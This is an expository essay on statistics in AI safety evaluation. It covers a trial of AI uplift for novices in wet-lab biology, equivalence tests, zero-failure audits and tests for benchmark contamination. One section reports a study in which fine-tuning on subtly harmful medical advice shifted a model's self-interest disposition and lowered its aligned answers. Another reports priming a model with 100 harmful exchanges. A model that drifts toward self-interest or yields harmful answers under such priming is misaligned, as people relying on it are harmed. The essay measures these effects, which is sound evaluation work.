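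Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* words the conclusion better. It says the data give "some confidence" that the models had no large effect, and that a larger sample would be needed to estimate the effect's size precisely. Its range for the effect, 0.69 to 2.4, matches the Bayesian interval for the core sequence rather than the wider frequentist one.

The laboratory trial's result seemed surprising partly because models do so well on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The lower end of that interval is just above the upper end of the laboratory trial's interval. Both results can be right, because this ratio compares accuracy on questions and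 the laboratory trial's compares completion of physical work.

### What the forecasters learned

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the result before it was known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports median forecasts of 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with models. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%. Virology experts were furthest off, with 30% and 40%.

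The trial is much stronger evidence about these forecasts than about the difference between the groups. If the true success rate with models had been 27%, a group of 77 would have produced four or fewer finishers less than once in a million trials. A 95% Wilson interval for the rate runs from 2% to 13%, which excludes even the superforecasters' 16%. The data therefore strongly reject the hypothesis that 27% succeed with models, although they do not reject the hypothesis that models make no difference. Parry and colleagues can fairly say that models were less useful than forecasters expected.

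The forecasters also estimated the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems right, because the trial ruled out a large effect on one group of users but not a moderate one. The small change also suggests that the forecasters did not read p = 0.759 as proof that models are harmless.

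The result is also out of date. The participants used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes in the transcripts. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer models. The trial cost about $1.9 million, and a co-author who wrote about its lessons for the evaluation group METR proposed running such trials every six months. The forecasters' median prediction for a 2026 repeat was 7% success with models. With groups of this size, a rise from 5% to 7% would be impossible to tell from chance.

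### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

To support a claim of no important effect, a researcher has to set a margin, the smallest effect that would be important. The usual null hypothesis is that there is no effect, but the null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the true effect is at least as large as the margin. The standard version runs two one-sided tests, one against an effect at or above the upper margin and one against an effect at or below the lower margin. If each uses α = 0.05, both reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margins. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test puts 5% in one tail. The overall error rate is still no more than 5%, because the true effect can't be beyond both margins at once.

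A small study that finds no difference is still unlikely to pass this test, because its interval will be too wide. In the Active Site trial, the 90% interval for the difference in success rates runs from about −8 to +5 percentage points. The trial would support the claim that models made no important difference if the margin were ten points, but not if it were a doubling of the success rate, because the interval for the ratio extends past 2. No one fixed a margin beforehand, so readers can choose the one that gives the conclusion they want.

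Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, did fix one in advance. Developers make models cheaper to run by, for example, storing their weights with fewer bits, and Kaplan wanted to know whether the answers get worse. Another model graded answers from 1 to 7, and he set the margin at 0.3 points on either side of zero. Four of his comparisons show that significance and equivalence are separate questions:

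| Comparison with the unmodified model | Difference (95% interval) | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with 4-bit weights | +0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12) | no | yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B with a speed-up called speculative decoding | −0.14 (−0.27 to −0.01) | yes | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B with 3-bit weights | −0.70 (−0.85 to −0.55) | yes | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B against itself, hard problems only | −0.33 (−0.72 to 0.07) | no | no |

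In the last row both sets of answers came from the same unmodified model, so the true difference is zero, but 40 problems were too few for the test to show that the difference was within the margin. If the margin is a doubling, the Active Site trial can't show that either.

### A test for drift in a model's dispositions

Safety tests describe a model's behavior on the day of the test, but later training can change that behavior. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts the earlier method to measure such changes. A disposition is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests or turning down resources that a task doesn't require. Kaplan calls the second tendency self-interest and measures changes in it with the following design.

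1. Write 30 questions and six paraphrases of each. Have each version of the model answer all 180 twice, and have another model label the answers.
2. Compare the two sets of answers from the same version. The true difference is zero, so this shows how much the measurement varies by chance and whether the test raises false alarms at the right rate. Across 40 versions, the 95% interval excluded zero twice, exactly the 5% expected.
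3. Create drift of known strength. Kaplan trained models on 6,000 answers to medical questions, of which between 0% and 100% were subtly harmful, and checked that the test detected the change.
4. Calculate the smallest drift the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. The standard errors come from resampling whole questions, so that the paraphrases of one question count as a group.
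5. Where no drift appears, report how large a drift the data still allow, using the 90% interval.

For Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 percentage points. After training on data that were 75% harmful, its answers on self-interest differed by −1.2 points (95% interval −3.2 to 1.4) from those of a version trained only on correct advice. With only a p-value, a researcher could say just that the difference wasn't significant, but Kaplan could make the much stronger claim that the drift was within about 3 points either way.

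He then switched off the model's reasoning and asked the same questions. The model now gave aligned answers less often than the version trained on correct advice, by 30 percentage points. The earlier equivalence result was correct for the model with its reasoning on, but a p-value or interval covers only the conditions the researcher sampled, and he had not sampled the model with its reasoning off.

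Kaplan acknowledges that he did not fix his reference margin of 5 points before the measurements, so readers should look at the reported bounds rather than at whether they pass. He also acknowledges that readings of an unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, and that the bound of 3 points doesn't include this variation. For rare behaviour, the main obstacle is the number of answers needed. Kaplan calculates that telling a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

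### What zero failures can show

Auditors often report that a model did nothing wrong in n attempts. The observed failure rate is then zero, but the true rate may not be. If the true rate is f and the attempts are independent, the probability of no failures is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest f that a one-sided test at the 5% level would not reject makes this probability equal to 0.05:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

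After zero failures in 300 attempts, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate f is below about 1%. Supporting a claim that f is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. A Bayesian who starts from a uniform prior on f gets almost the same limit as the frequentist, with n + 1 in place of n, the number of attempts.

In one of Kaplan's experiments, for example, he placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the conversation before each question, and the unmodified Qwen model gave no harmful answers to 194 medical questions. The 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers at 1.5%. But the model that labelled the answers detected only 77% of answers known to be harmful, which raises the limit to about 2%. The limit doesn't apply to another 46 questions that went unanswered. It also doesn't apply to questions an attacker would choose to cause a failure,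 because those are not drawn at random from the same pool as the ones tested.

The rule also shows that a clean record is weak evidence against rare failures. If a model gave a harmful answer once in 10,000 questions, an audit of 194 questions would have about a 2% chance of finding one. At that rate, a service answering a million such questions a day would give about 100 harmful answers.

### Null hypotheses that are true by construction

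In some audits the point null can be exactly true, which avoids much of the dispute over point nulls, since that comes from doubt that any effect is exactly zero. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model's training data included a benchmark, which would inflate the model's score on it. Many benchmarks are files that list the questions in an arbitrary order. A model that memorised part of the file may assign that order a higher probability than other orders, but there is no reason to expect this if the model never saw the file.

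The auditor computes the probability the model assigns to the questions in their published order, then does the same for many random orders. Yonatan Oren and colleagues proposed a test of this kind in 2023. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles).

With 99 shuffles, the published order has 100 possible ranks, all equally likely if the model never saw it. It would then come first with probability 0.01, so rejecting at p = 0.01 gives a false positive rate of exactly 1%. This holds even for small samples, without assuming a normal distribution or knowing how the model works.

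Several objections to p-values are weaker here. Putting a lump of prior probability on the null is plainly right, because "the file was not in the training data" can be exactly true. When the published order ranks first, no result is more extreme, so the p-value is the probability of the observed rank alone and Jeffreys's objection to tail areas doesn't apply. The Bayes factor is then also easy to calculate. If a model trained on the file would rank the published order first 80% of the time, BF01 with 99 shuffles is 0.01/0.80, or 80 to 1 in favour of contamination. With 9,999 shuffles, it would be 8,000 to 1.

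The probability that a single accusation is correct still depends on the prior probability of contamination. An auditor who tests 1,000 uncontaminated pairs of models and benchmarks at the 1% level should expect ten false alarms. A large p-value doesn't show that a model is uncontaminated, since its developer might have shuffled the questions before training on them or included only paraphrases. The guarantee on the false-alarm rate also fails if the published order has a pattern, such as easy questions first, because a model could assign that order a higher probability without having seen the file. Benchmark creators can prevent this by shuffling the questions at random before publishing them.

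Kaplan's earlier study uses a null of this kind to check his own software. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes words and the full model accepts or replaces them under a rule that, by a theorem, leaves the distribution of answers unchanged. A difference in graded quality is therefore a reason to suspect the program, and this check exposed two bugs during development. The significant result of −0.14 on Llama may reflect another problem in the program, rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which the theorem does not account for, or a false alarm of the kind a 5% test sometimes produces when nothing is wrong. Kaplan could not tell which with the prompts he had.
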